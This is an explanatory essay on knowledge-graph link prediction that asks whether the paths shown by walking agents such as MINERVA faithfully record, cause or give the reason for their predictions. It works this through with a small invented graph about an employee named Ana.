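# Paths as explanations in knowledge-graph reasoning: does the path shown give the model's real reason?

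## Knowledge graphs, missing links and paths

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, companies and countries, and each edge is a relation between two of them. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) defines it as a directed labelled graph, meaning that every edge has a direction and a name. Each fact is written as a triple (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Search engines, question-answering systems and recommender systems use knowledge graphs.

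Knowledge graphs leave out many true facts, and researchers have built models that predict the missing ones. Some of these models are agents that start at an entity, choose one edge at a time to follow, and answer with the entity where they stop. The path is then presented to the user as the explanation. It is easy to believe because the user can look up the facts in it. But a chain of true facts can make an answer look well founded even if the model didn't use those facts to produce it, so it is an open question whether the path shown reflects how the model reached its answer.

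### A small graph with a gap

The following invented graph describes Ana, her employer Orbis and a few places.

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | employed by | Orbis |
| Ana | born in | Lille |
| Ana | speaks | Spanish |
| Orbis | based in | France |
| Orbis | has office in | Spain |
| Lille | located in | France |
| Lille | twinned with | Cologne |
| Spanish | official in | Spain |

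No triple gives the country where Ana works. Suppose that it is France, so that (Ana, works in, France) is true and missing.

Real graphs have gaps like this on a large scale. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) reports that in October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase, then the largest open-source knowledge graph, had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites an earlier finding that between 69% and 99% of the entities in popular graphs lacked at least one property that others of their class had. Google has since closed Freebase, but Wikidata, the structured-data sister of Wikipedia, also has gaps. It now contains over 120 million entities, and OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) reports that its entries for politicians often lack a birth date or the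 positions they have held.

The gaps are also uneven. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) compared Wikidata's entries for oil paintings and found that 48% of the Brazilian ones were stubs, while none of the French ones were. The study measured how specific, well referenced and well connected each entry was, so its result is evidence of uneven detail, not a count of missing triples.

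In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) trace missing facts to four causes: the graph's sources have gaps, some documents are inaccessible, extraction software misses statements, and human editors run out of time. A missing triple is therefore only weak evidence that the fact is false. For example, the graph above has no triple (Ana, speaks, French). Under the closed-world assumption, which suits a complete company database, this would mean that Ana does not speak French. Under the open-world assumption, which most web-scale graphs use, whether she speaks French is unknown.

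### Link prediction and its scores

Link prediction is the task of finding the missing triples. The model is usually given a query, which is a triple without its tail, written (head, relation, ?). For Ana the query is (Ana, works in, ?), and the model returns a ranked list of entities. Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017), in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*, distinguish this task from fact prediction, where the model receives a whole triple and judges whether it is true. A fact-prediction model can also answer queries, but only by trying every entity as the tail, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of entities.

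Embedding models, a large family, learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and each relation, and they answer queries by geometry. A simple example is TransE, introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013). TransE treats a relation as a shift in space, so the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the tail's vector. The score of a triple (h, r, t) is the distance ‖h + r − t‖, and a smaller distance means a more credible triple. Training starts from random vectors. It takes a known triple, corrupts it by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors so that the known triple's distance becomes smaller than the corrupted one's by a set margin. If training places Ana at (1, 2) and gives "works in" the vector (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3). If France lies at (4, 2) and Spain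 at (6, 3), their distances from that point are 1 and 2, so France ranks above Spain. Ana's employer, birthplace and language all affected her vector during training, along with thousands of triples about other entities, but the final calculation uses only the resulting positions and contains no premise that a reader could inspect as a reason. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) rates embedding models as efficient but poorly explainable.

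To test a model, researchers withhold some known triples from training, turn each into a query, and note where the model ranks the withheld answer. Two summary figures are standard. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks among the top k. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, averages one divided by the rank over all N queries:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

If a model ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 4th and 20th, Hits@1 and Hits@3 are both 1/3, Hits@10 is 2/3, and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.43. If the third answer had ranked 2,000th instead, MRR would have fallen only to 0.42, while the mean rank would have jumped from about 8 to 668. Niu and colleagues consider MRR and Hits@k more reliable than the mean rank because a single very low rank affects them less.

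These scores can penalize a model for correct answers. Suppose that a test triple states that Ana also speaks French, and the model ranks Spanish first and French second. Spanish is also correct, so it should not count against the model. Bordes and colleagues proposed the usual remedy, filtered ranking, which removes every other correct answer found in the dataset before computing the rank. Filtering cannot remove true answers that are missing from the dataset, so predicting one of them still lowers the model's score.

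Dong and colleagues measured the effect of such faulty labels on their own system. They had labelled a candidate triple false whenever Freebase listed a different value for the same entity and relation. The part of their system that predicts from the graph scored 0.943 against those labels, but 0.843 against labels from human raters who researched each triple. The score is the chance that a random true triple ranks above a random false one. They regard the drop as small enough to justify the shortcut, though 0.1 is more than the gap between many competing models.

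Hits@k and MRR don't measure how a model arrived at its ranking. A model that ranks France first for Ana gets the top score whether it used her employer or her birthplace.

### Paths, path types and rules

A path is a chain of known triples that leads from the head entity of a query to a candidate answer. Two steps along the arrows take a walker from Ana to France in two ways:

- Ana → employed by → Orbis → based in → France
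- Ana → born in → Lille → located in → France

Two more paths of the same length lead to Spain:

- Ana → employed by → Orbis → has office in → Spain
- Ana → speaks → Spanish → official in → Spain

The only other two-step walk runs through Lille to its twin city, Cologne.

Path models usually work on a graph with inverse edges. For every triple (e₁, r, e₂), their builders add (e₂, r⁻¹, e₁), which records the same fact in the opposite direction. For example, (Orbis, employed by⁻¹, Ana) records that Orbis employs Ana. Das and colleagues found these edges important because they let an agent step back from a wrong turn. Inverse edges also let a path run through a shared neighbour. Dong and colleagues give the example of two people who have a child in common and are therefore likely to be married. The path follows a "parent of" edge from one parent to the child, then the inverse edge to the other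 parent. Inverse edges also turn a question about a missing head into an ordinary query, since (?, employed by, Orbis) becomes (Orbis, employed by⁻¹, ?).

Inverse edges add longer routes to the Ana graph. One goes from Ana to Spanish, then to Spain, back along "has office in" to Orbis, and on to France. Another four-step route goes from Ana to Spain through Lille, France and Orbis. Graphs large enough to be useful have many more routes. FB15K-237, a benchmark cut from Freebase, has 14,505 entities with about 20 outgoing edges each on average, not counting inverses. At that rate, there are nearly 8,000 three-step walks from one entity. A model has to select among them or weigh them, and a display has room for only a few.

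A path's type is its sequence of relations, without the entities. The path through Orbis to France has the type ⟨employed by, based in⟩, and the same type connects any other employee to the country where their employer is based. Written as an if-then statement, a path type is a rule. In this case, the rule is that if Y employs X and Y is based in Z, then X works in Z. Schramm and colleagues use a similar rule to conclude that Klara works in Munich, because she builds a certain car and the factory for that car is in Munich. Dong and colleagues' system learned from Freebase, among other rules, that a person probably attended the same school as a sibling.

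These rules have exceptions, and rule confidence is the share of cases in which a rule holds. The four short paths from Ana differ in strength as evidence. Most people work in the country where their employer is based, though an office abroad weakens that inference. The office is some evidence that Ana works in Spain, but it is equally good evidence that each of her colleagues in France works there. Her language is poor evidence because Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and the path ends in Spain only because the small graph omits the others. Her birthplace is not much better, since people move. The paths through her employer's base and her birthplace both lead to France, but only the first has anything to do with her job.

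The usefulness of a path type also depends on the query. Niu and colleagues give ⟨born in, located in⟩ as an example of a rule for inferring a person's nationality. That inference is reasonable, though it can be wrong. The same two relations, passing through the same entities, are much weaker evidence of where someone works.

### Why people want a path

Accuracy is not the main appeal of using paths, since they can help or hurt the ranking depending on the graph. Das and colleagues tested their walking agent, MINERVA, on KINSHIP, a small benchmark of family relations. It reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.720, while the embedding model DistMult reached 0.878. But on the hardest version of a task about countries and their regions, MINERVA scored 95.1 out of 100, while three embedding models scored between 15.8 and 86.0.

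Paths are more clearly useful to someone who has to decide what to do with a prediction, such as a curator who must accept or reject (Ana, works in, France). The path through Orbis gives her two facts to look up, and she can then judge whether they make the conclusion likely, whereas a distance of 1 in a vector space gives her nothing to check. OpenSanctions has built a similar check into PoliLoom, a tool for filling gaps in Wikidata's records of politicians. Language models extract candidate facts from Wikipedia articles, and a volunteer compares each one side by side with its source before accepting or rejecting it. A fact that a model infers from other facts has no source passage, but a curator can check the path instead. This may also save time, which matters because, as Razniewski and colleagues point out, graphs with over 100 million items leave few human hours for each gap.

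A mistake does more harm in medicine. Link prediction is used in drug discovery, where a model might predict that a drug treats a disease because the drug blocks a protein that contributes to the disease. A doctor who sees that path can ask whether the protein matters at this stage of the illness, or whether the drug reaches the right tissue at a safe dose. She can reject the prediction because one link in the path is weak, even without knowing how the model works.

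Schramm and colleagues list other uses for explanations, including finding faults in the model itself. They cite an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark the horse pictures happened to share. An explanation of the classifier exposed the flaw. Finding such faults demands more of an explanation than the curator's task does. She can use any sound path to decide about a single fact, whatever part it played in the prediction. Someone looking for a fault like the watermark needs the path the model relied on, because a more plausible one would hide the fault. Das and colleagues call their agent's paths an "interpretable provenance" for its predictions, which is a claim about where the predictions came from.

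## What makes a path the reason for a prediction

A path can have merits other than being the source of a prediction, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers the query (Ana, works in, ?) with France and displays a path. The path can have five desirable properties, none of which guarantees the next: its edges exist in the graph, it ends at the predicted answer, people find it plausible, it supports the conclusion, and the model used it.

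Every edge of Ana → born in → Lille → twinned with → Cologne exists in the graph, but the path ends in Cologne and doesn't support the answer France. A system that produces its answer and its path separately can show a path that doesn't lead to its answer, but a walking agent can't, because it answers with the entity where it stops.

The four-step path from Ana to Spanish, Spain, Orbis and then France ends at the answer. But few people would find it plausible, because it leaves out the one fact that connects Ana to Orbis, that she works there.

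Suppose the graph covers only staff whose employers have moved them abroad. Almost nobody in it works in their country of birth, so the path through her birthplace is evidence against France. Many people would still find the path convincing, including a curator who doesn't know how the graph's builders chose its entries.

The path through Orbis supports the conclusion in any ordinary graph. But the model may have ranked France first because of Ana's birthplace. In that case, the path is a good argument for the answer but played no part in the prediction.

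A model can also use a path that is worthless as evidence. If the model relied on Ana's birthplace in the graph of relocated staff, a developer needs to see the path through Lille. A researcher can check the other four properties without running the model. She can look up the edges and the endpoint, ask people whether the path is plausible, and estimate support from data, for example from rule confidence. But she needs evidence about the model to find out whether it used the path.

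### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on interpretability, which studies how people can understand machine-learning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

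Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. A rater can tell whether the path through Orbis is a good reason, but not whether the model used it. If she understood the model well enough to know that, she would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though they don't show how the model decides.

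Experiments also show that an explanation's plausibility and its fidelity to the model do not always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to steer models away from a planted shortcut. Two of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another could make models more robust when the shortcut changed, while lowering fidelity.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They prefer to ask which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough for. But it is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is because "true reasoning process" has no agreed meaning.

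### Record, cause and reason

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two things "faithful" could mean. An explanation can be called faithful when the model's internal computation passes through it, or when removing it lowers the model's score. For paths, it helps to separate these two senses and add a third.

A path is faithful as a record if the model followed it to produce the answer. This can be checked using the model's design and a log of the run. If the log shows that an agent moved from Ana to Orbis, then to France, and stopped, the path through Orbis is faithful as a record.

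A path is faithful as a cause if the prediction depends on it, so that changing the path changes the prediction or its score. A researcher can't learn this from a log and has to make the change and see what happens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition for driving models that write down their reasoning before they steer. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the written reasoning, the car's planned route must turn right, and nothing else in the input may override the change. In Ana's case, the researcher could move Orbis's base to Belgium and check whether the answer becomes Belgium. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a related test from the user's side, in which someone who has seen the explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions.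 Someone who has seen the path through Orbis would predict Belgium if Orbis's base moved there.

Dependence has two sides, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, define strictly for graph neural networks, models that compute by passing information along a graph's edges. An explanation is sufficient if no change to the rest of the input alters the output, and necessary if every change to the explanation does. Practical measures relax both conditions. Write s(all) for the model's score for France on the full graph. Two common measures are then:

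comprehensiveness = s(all) − s(all without the path)

sufficiency = s(all) − s(the path alone)

A faithful path should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Suppose s(all) is 0.9 and the model also gives France 0.9 when it has only the path through Orbis or only the path through Lille. Removing the Orbis path doesn't change the score, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for an irrelevant path. Keeping only the Orbis path doesn't change the score either, so its sufficiency score is 0, which is ideal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They studied explanations that mark parts of an input, not paths, and reconstructed eight measures in a common form. All eight compare the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they concern faithfulness as a cause, and none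 involves checking a record.

The path a model followed is not always what its answer depended on. If an agent walked through Orbis to reach France and that edge were removed, it might walk through Lille instead and answer France with the same score. The original path was a true record of what the agent did, but the answer didn't depend on it. An answer can also depend on an edge the model never followed. An embedding model such as TransE doesn't walk a path when it answers, but if its builders removed (Ana, employed by, Orbis) from the training data and retrained it, Ana's vector would shift and France might fall in the ranking.

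A path is faithful as a reason if the model took it because of the features that make it evidence for the answer. An agent might always move to the neighbour with the most connections, which for Ana is Orbis, a large company. The agent goes through Orbis to France, so the record of its path is true. If Orbis moves to Belgium, the agent answers Belgium, so the path also affects the answer. But the agent would go through Orbis first even if the query asked for Ana's mother tongue, so it doesn't choose Orbis because Orbis employs her.

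Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Causation alone does not seem to be enough. Suppose a low reading on a barometer startles a man into dropping it. As he picks up the pieces, he sees black clouds through the window and concludes that it will rain. The reading caused his belief, but the clouds are his reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several rival accounts. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. This is close to faithfulness as a cause. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* adds the condition that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that it supports the conclusion.

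A graph model can meet a version of this condition without having beliefs, as long as its choice of path responds to what makes the path good evidence. To test this, a researcher has to vary the strength of the evidence while leaving the path in place. She could train the agent on a graph in which most people work outside the country where their employer is based, and see whether it stops following ⟨employed by, based in⟩. She could also change the query and see whether the agent takes a different edge. If the agent follows the same path after both changes, it isn't choosing that path for its value as evidence.

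This third sense matters because users assume it. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people who see an explanation attribute intentions to the model, and that a technically faithful explanation misleads them if those intentions don't match what the model does. They examine text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers commonly call the highlights faithful because they are provably the predictor's only input.

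One of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented examples is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and regrets only that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often goes with negative reviews, so it has in effect already classified this one as negative. But its training rewarded highlights like those that people choose, so it passes on the word "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the output to positive. Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in real systems. For one system, a separate classifier given only the positions of the highlighted words could predict the system's output on film reviews 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, only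 that nothing in the design prevents it.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

In their survey, Schramm and colleagues divide the field into interpretable machine learning and explainable AI, partly on the basis of faithfulness. Interpretable machine learning covers models whose decision process people can follow by default, and they consider these models' explanations faithful to that process. Explainable AI covers post-hoc explanation, where a separate method relates a black box's output to its input. Because this method is external to the model, "faithfulness is not guaranteed". They class pathfinding methods as interpretable, along with methods that mine rules and some that use embeddings, and they identify MINERVA as the first interpretable pathfinding method.

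Their test is whether finding the path is part of making the prediction, and they fault an earlier system, DeepPath, for separating the two. They don't apply this test evenly. They class CrossE as interpretable, though it predicts a missing link from vectors and only then looks for paths from the head to the predicted tail, and for similar paths between other pairs that the same relation already joins. They also class as interpretable a recommender system by Ai and colleagues that chooses an item with an embedding model, lists the paths from user to item, and shows the one to which the embedding assigns the highest probability. This system uses the same vectors to choose the item and rank the paths, so its paths are more closely tied to the prediction than CrossE's. But both systems look for paths after making the prediction, so the paths don't record how they reached it.

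Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that needs verification, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

### The argument from design

The case for trusting a walking agent's path is short:

1. The model's answer is the entity where its walk ends.
2. The user can see the whole walk.
3. Therefore the path is a faithful explanation of the answer.

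For an agent that takes a single walk, the statement about the answer is true by definition. When a model combines many walks, the statement needs care because one displayed path accounts for only part of the score. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) presents a separate post-hoc explainer for graph neural networks that reason over paths, because their predictions remain hard to interpret.

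The statement about visibility is true of the edges but not of how the agent chose between them. The policy gave each of Ana's three outgoing edges a probability. The user sees that the agent took "employed by", but not why the policy gave that edge a higher probability than "born in".

The argument therefore shows that the path is a faithful record of the agent's moves, but it only partly shows that the path caused the answer. If we change the graph so that Orbis is based in Belgium, and the agent makes the same moves as before, it must answer Belgium. But the policy may respond to the change by going through Lille, in which case the agent will answer France again. We can only find out which happens by experiment.

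The argument does not establish faithfulness as a reason. That would require a further premise, that the policy chose each edge because of its bearing on the query. A policy could instead select France based on what training has stored in Ana's vector, and go through Orbis only because that route leads to France. Ana's vector would then correspond to "Iran" in the film review, and the path to "disappointed".

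Self-explainable graph neural networks offer a test of a similar argument. These models classify whole graphs by using an extractor to pick out a small part of the graph and a classifier to assign a label from that part. The user sees that part as the explanation. In 2023, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* found it hard to assert that such models are faithful by design, since their faithfulness varied widely between datasets.

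*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several popular designs can be as accurate as possible while showing irrelevant explanations. In one example, the model must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes the classifier only the violet node if blue is in the majority and only the green node otherwise. The classifier has learned which answer each node signals, so it is always right. The explanation shown to the user is that single green or violet node, with no sign of the count that determined the answer.

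This also happened when nobody planted the code. On this task, Azzolin and colleagues trained two designs with their usual objectives, tuned to keep explanations small. Both reached about 98% accuracy or more, and both gave explanations that highlighted green and violet nodes. It doesn't always happen, since another design, trained on images of handwritten digits, correctly picked out the digit.

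A walking agent has less freedom than these extractors because its path has to follow existing edges and end at the answer, so it can't point to an arbitrary node. This constraint rules out the simplest codes, but it doesn't determine which of several routes to France the agent takes, or why.

### A path attached afterwards

Suppose a black-box model predicts (Ana, works in, France) without walking the graph. A separate program receives this triple and the graph, but has no access to the model. It lists the paths from Ana to France and displays the one that people are likely to find most convincing, which goes through Orbis.

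The path's edges exist, it ends at the answer, people find it plausible, and it supports the conclusion. But it is false as a record of how the black box made the prediction, because the black box never followed it. The path might still be a cause of the prediction, if the fact that Orbis employs Ana shaped the black box during training. However, the program never checked whether the path was a cause or a reason, so it would be either one only by luck.

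The program would display the same path if the black box were replaced with a model that relies on birthplaces, or with a random draw that happened to land on France. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a similar established result, that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if the method's output stays the same when someone randomizes the model's weights. If the black box had wrongly answered Spain, the program would have found a path for that answer too, through the Orbis office there. In a large graph, with thousands of short walks from each entity, the program would seldom fail to find a path.

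A walking agent that actually went through Orbis would display the same path. The two systems differ in how they produced their answers, and we can't detect that difference by inspecting the path or surveying users.

Some real systems come close to attaching a path to a prediction already made, sometimes for good reasons. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) adapts a walking agent to a case where both ends of the path are already known. Given the hypothesis that a drug treats a disease, the agent looks for a path from one to the other. The paths are meant to help validate the hypothesis, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how anyone arrived at it. However, the term "fidelity" can mislead, because here it measures whether the path connects the drug to the disease, not whether it reflects any model's reasoning.

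A program that explains a prediction afterwards can do better if it has access to the model that made it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure for text that would also work for paths. The model makes its decision from the full input, a selector then picks out some evidence, and a check confirms that the model reaches the same decision from that evidence alone. A path that passed this check would be enough for the model to reach its answer, though the model might have used other facts as well. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) instead looks for the paths that most influence a trained model's prediction. Both approaches provide evidence about what caused the prediction, even though they find the path afterwards.

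Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, formalize the causal idea for knowledge graphs. They define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most. In their example, removing one triple drops a prediction from 1st to 16th place, and removing a certain pair drops it to 31st, so a user has to weigh a shorter explanation against a stronger one. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and most algorithms only estimate its effect.

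They also point out that these algorithms ignore what the triples mean. The most influential triple for Ana's workplace could be (Lille, twinned with, Cologne). A developer would learn from this that something is wrong with the model, but a curator would have no more reason to accept the prediction.

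## How a walking agent reaches its answer

Many walking agents follow the design of MINERVA, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2017. MINERVA receives only the head entity and the relation, so it has to find the answer by walking through the graph. Most earlier path models had to be given both ends of a path. Some collected random paths between the two entities, whatever the query. DeepPath trained an agent to look for better paths, but gave it the answer entity as part of its input.

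### One step of the walk

At each step, the agent's input is the query, here (Ana, works in, ?), and the entity it has reached. It can take any edge leaving that entity, including inverse edges. Das and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance, at two or three on the standard benchmarks. They also add an edge from every entity to itself, which lets an agent that reaches an answer early stay there until the steps run out.

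The agent also needs a memory of its route. A recurrent neural network of the kind called an LSTM condenses the walk so far into a vector, h_t, and updates it after each move:

h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, [a_{t−1}; o_t])

Here a_{t−1} is the vector of the relation the agent has just followed, o_t is the vector of the entity it has reached, and the semicolon joins the two end to end. The policy then gives each available edge a probability:

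d_t = softmax(A_t W₂ ReLU(W₁[h_t; o_t; r_q]))

The inner bracket joins the history, the current entity and the vector of the query relation, r_q. Two layers of learned weights, W₁ and W₂, with ReLU setting negative values to zero between them, turn these into a single vector that serves as a template for the next edge. The matrix A_t has one row for each available edge, which joins the vector of the edge's relation to the vector of the entity it leads to. Multiplying a row by the template gives that edge's score. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that add up to 1.

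Suppose that at Ana the edge to her employer scores 1.61, the edge to her birthplace 1.39 and the edge to her language 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 5, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. (To keep the example small, it leaves out inverse edges and the option of staying put.) From Orbis, the policy gives France 0.7 and Spain 0.3. From Lille, it gives France 0.9 and Cologne 0.1. From Spanish, the only way on is to Spain. The probability of a whole walk is the product of its steps:

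| Walk from Ana | First step | Second step | Whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| born in Lille, located in France | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| employed by Orbis, based in France | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| employed by Orbis, has office in Spain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| speaks Spanish, official in Spain | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| born in Lille, twinned with Cologne | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

### Training on the answer alone

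The agent learns these probabilities in training, without being shown any good paths. The builders turn each known triple into a query. They have to hide the triple's own edge because otherwise the agent could step straight to the answer, as Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Theseus in the Graph* (2026). MINERVA takes 20 walks for each query. A walk earns a reward of 1 if it ends at the correct entity and 0 otherwise, whatever path it took.

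The training algorithm, REINFORCE, then adjusts all the weights and vectors. For each walk, it moves them in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ Σ_t log π(a_t)

where R is the walk's reward, b is a moving average of rewards, and π(a_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the edge taken at step t. A walk that earns more than b makes its own edges more probable, and a walk that earns less makes them less probable. Das and colleagues add a term that favours spreading probability over several edges, so that the agent keeps trying different paths.

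To see what this rewards, suppose that Ana's colleague Ben was also born in Lille and also speaks Spanish. The graph records that he works in France, and the policy gives his edges the same probabilities as Ana's. Of his 20 walks, about seven reach France through Orbis and seven through Lille. Three end in Spain through Orbis, two in Spain through his language, and one in Cologne. If b is 0.7, each walk to France counts for 0.3 and every other walk for −0.7. At the first step, the three edges then collect:

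- birthplace: 7 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = 1.4
- employer: 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0
- language: −2 × 0.7 = −1.4

If we assume training can adjust each edge's score separately, this update makes the agent more likely to start with a birthplace. Ben's employer is better evidence of where he works, but under the current policy, walks through Lille end in France more often. The reward depends only on where a walk ends, so the strength of the evidence affects training only if it changes how often walks succeed.

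*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) trains language models to answer questions with the help of graph paths. Citing earlier work, it notes that a reward for the answer alone may not distinguish reasoning along a path from taking a shortcut, so its reward also depends on agreement with the path behind the question.

### From walks to a ranked list

During training, the agent picks edges at random according to their probabilities. To answer a query, it uses beam search, which keeps the 50 most probable partial walks after each step and drops the rest. MINERVA then ranks entities by the probability of the walk that reached them, and entities that no surviving walk reached come last. When several walks reach the same entity, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) uses the highest of their probabilities, and Hernandez and colleagues apply the same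 rule when they evaluate MINERVA.

For Ana, this rule gives France 0.36, Spain 0.15 and Cologne 0.04, so the answer is France. The displayed path is the one through her birthplace because it scores 0.01 higher than the path through her employer. The user doesn't see the employer path or the margin between the two.

The path shown also depends on the beam width, the number of walks the search keeps at each step. A beam that kept only one walk would follow the most probable edge each time, from Ana to Orbis and then to France, so the user would see the path through her employer. The explanation would be different even though the policy and the answer were the same. A model that added up the probabilities of the walks to each entity would give France a score of 0.71, which neither path alone would account for.

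### What the design guarantees

MINERVA's displayed path is faithful as a record because the agent's search followed it. Under the highest-probability rule, France's score is the product of the probabilities of the two choices on that path, 0.4 × 0.9. The path through Orbis does not contribute to the score.

The guarantee does not cover faithfulness as a cause. If we delete the edge from Ana to Lille without retraining the agent, the scores of her other two edges stay the same. Softmax now divides all the probability between those two, so the probability of the edge to Orbis rises from 0.5 to 0.83. France's score rises from 0.36 to 0.83 × 0.7 = 0.58, and France remains the answer, ahead of Spain at 0.25. The comprehensiveness of the displayed path is therefore 0.36 − 0.58 = −0.22, as if the path had been evidence against France.

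If we instead delete the edge from Lille to France, all the probability at Lille goes to Cologne, whose score becomes 0.4. France keeps only the 0.35 it gets through Orbis, so the agent now answers that Ana works in Cologne. In a full graph, inverse edges and the option to stay would take some of that probability, so Cologne might not have the highest score. But the two deletions break the same displayed path and have opposite effects on the answer, because an edge's probability is a share of the probability available at one entity and so depends on the competing edges as well as on its own score.

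### Why the agent took each edge

The policy formula also shows what the path leaves out. Each row of A_t joins two vectors, so an edge's score is the sum of two parts:

score = r · u + e · v

Here r is the vector of the edge's relation, e is the vector of the entity it leads to, and u and v are the two halves of the template. The birthplace edge's score of 1.39 could come entirely from the relation "born in", or it could be the sum of −0.5 for the relation and 1.89 for Lille, and the user would see the same path in both cases. In the first case, the policy favours birthplaces when the query asks where someone works. In the second, it favours Lille, perhaps because walks through Lille often earned a reward in training.

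The agent also chooses each step without looking beyond the next entity. When it leaves Ana, its input includes the vector for Lille but not the fact that Lille is in France. If the prospect of reaching France affected the choice, it did so through what training stored in the vectors and weights, which a user can't read.

Builders can remove part of this hidden influence by setting all entity vectors to zero. According to Lin and colleagues, MINERVA's published results on KINSHIP and on UMLS, a small medical benchmark, come from a version that does this. In that version, only relations can affect an edge's score, so two edges with the same relation always tie. Its paths are closer to applications of a rule, although the user still can't see why the policy favours one relation over another.

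Das and colleagues offer some evidence that the policy responds to the query. When the query asks whom someone works for, MINERVA gives a much higher probability to the edge "coaches team" than to "athlete plays in league". We would expect this if the agent chose edges for their value as evidence, and an agent that always moved to the best-connected neighbour would not do it. But the evidence is a few illustrated cases, not a count over many queries.

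The agent was less accurate when its memory of the route was removed and it chose each edge from the current entity and the query alone. Hits@1 fell from 0.605 to about 0.33 on KINSHIP, and Hits@10 fell from 0.456 to 0.408 on FB15K-237. In a third test, the agent had to follow a list of compass directions across a grid. Without its history, it reached the right cell in 23% of cases on routes of two to four steps and in 4% on routes of eight to ten.

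Family relations show why the route can matter. Suppose an agent looking for someone's uncle has reached a man. It should follow "brother" next if he is the person's father, but not if he is the person's husband. Without the history, the agent can't tell how it reached him. Performance on KINSHIP may also have dropped more because of the zeroed entity vectors. If the test used that version, the agent without history had little information besides the query relation.

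The KINSHIP result is evidence that earlier edges influence later choices, as they would in an agent that combines relations into useful path types. The evidence from FB15K-237 is weaker, because the agent kept about nine-tenths of its Hits@10 score without memory of its route. Both results are averages over many queries, so we can't use them to determine whether the agent went through Lille because Ana was born there or because of something stored in Lille's vector.

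### What came after MINERVA

Newer models score higher than MINERVA, but many keep its basic design. Lin and colleagues kept the policy and changed the training, partly by using an embedding model to reward answers missing from the graph. Their agent raised MRR on FB15K-237 from 0.293 to 0.407. Niu and colleagues describe other variants, including one that uses logical rules to guide the choice of edges and one that adds attention over the graph to the agent's input.

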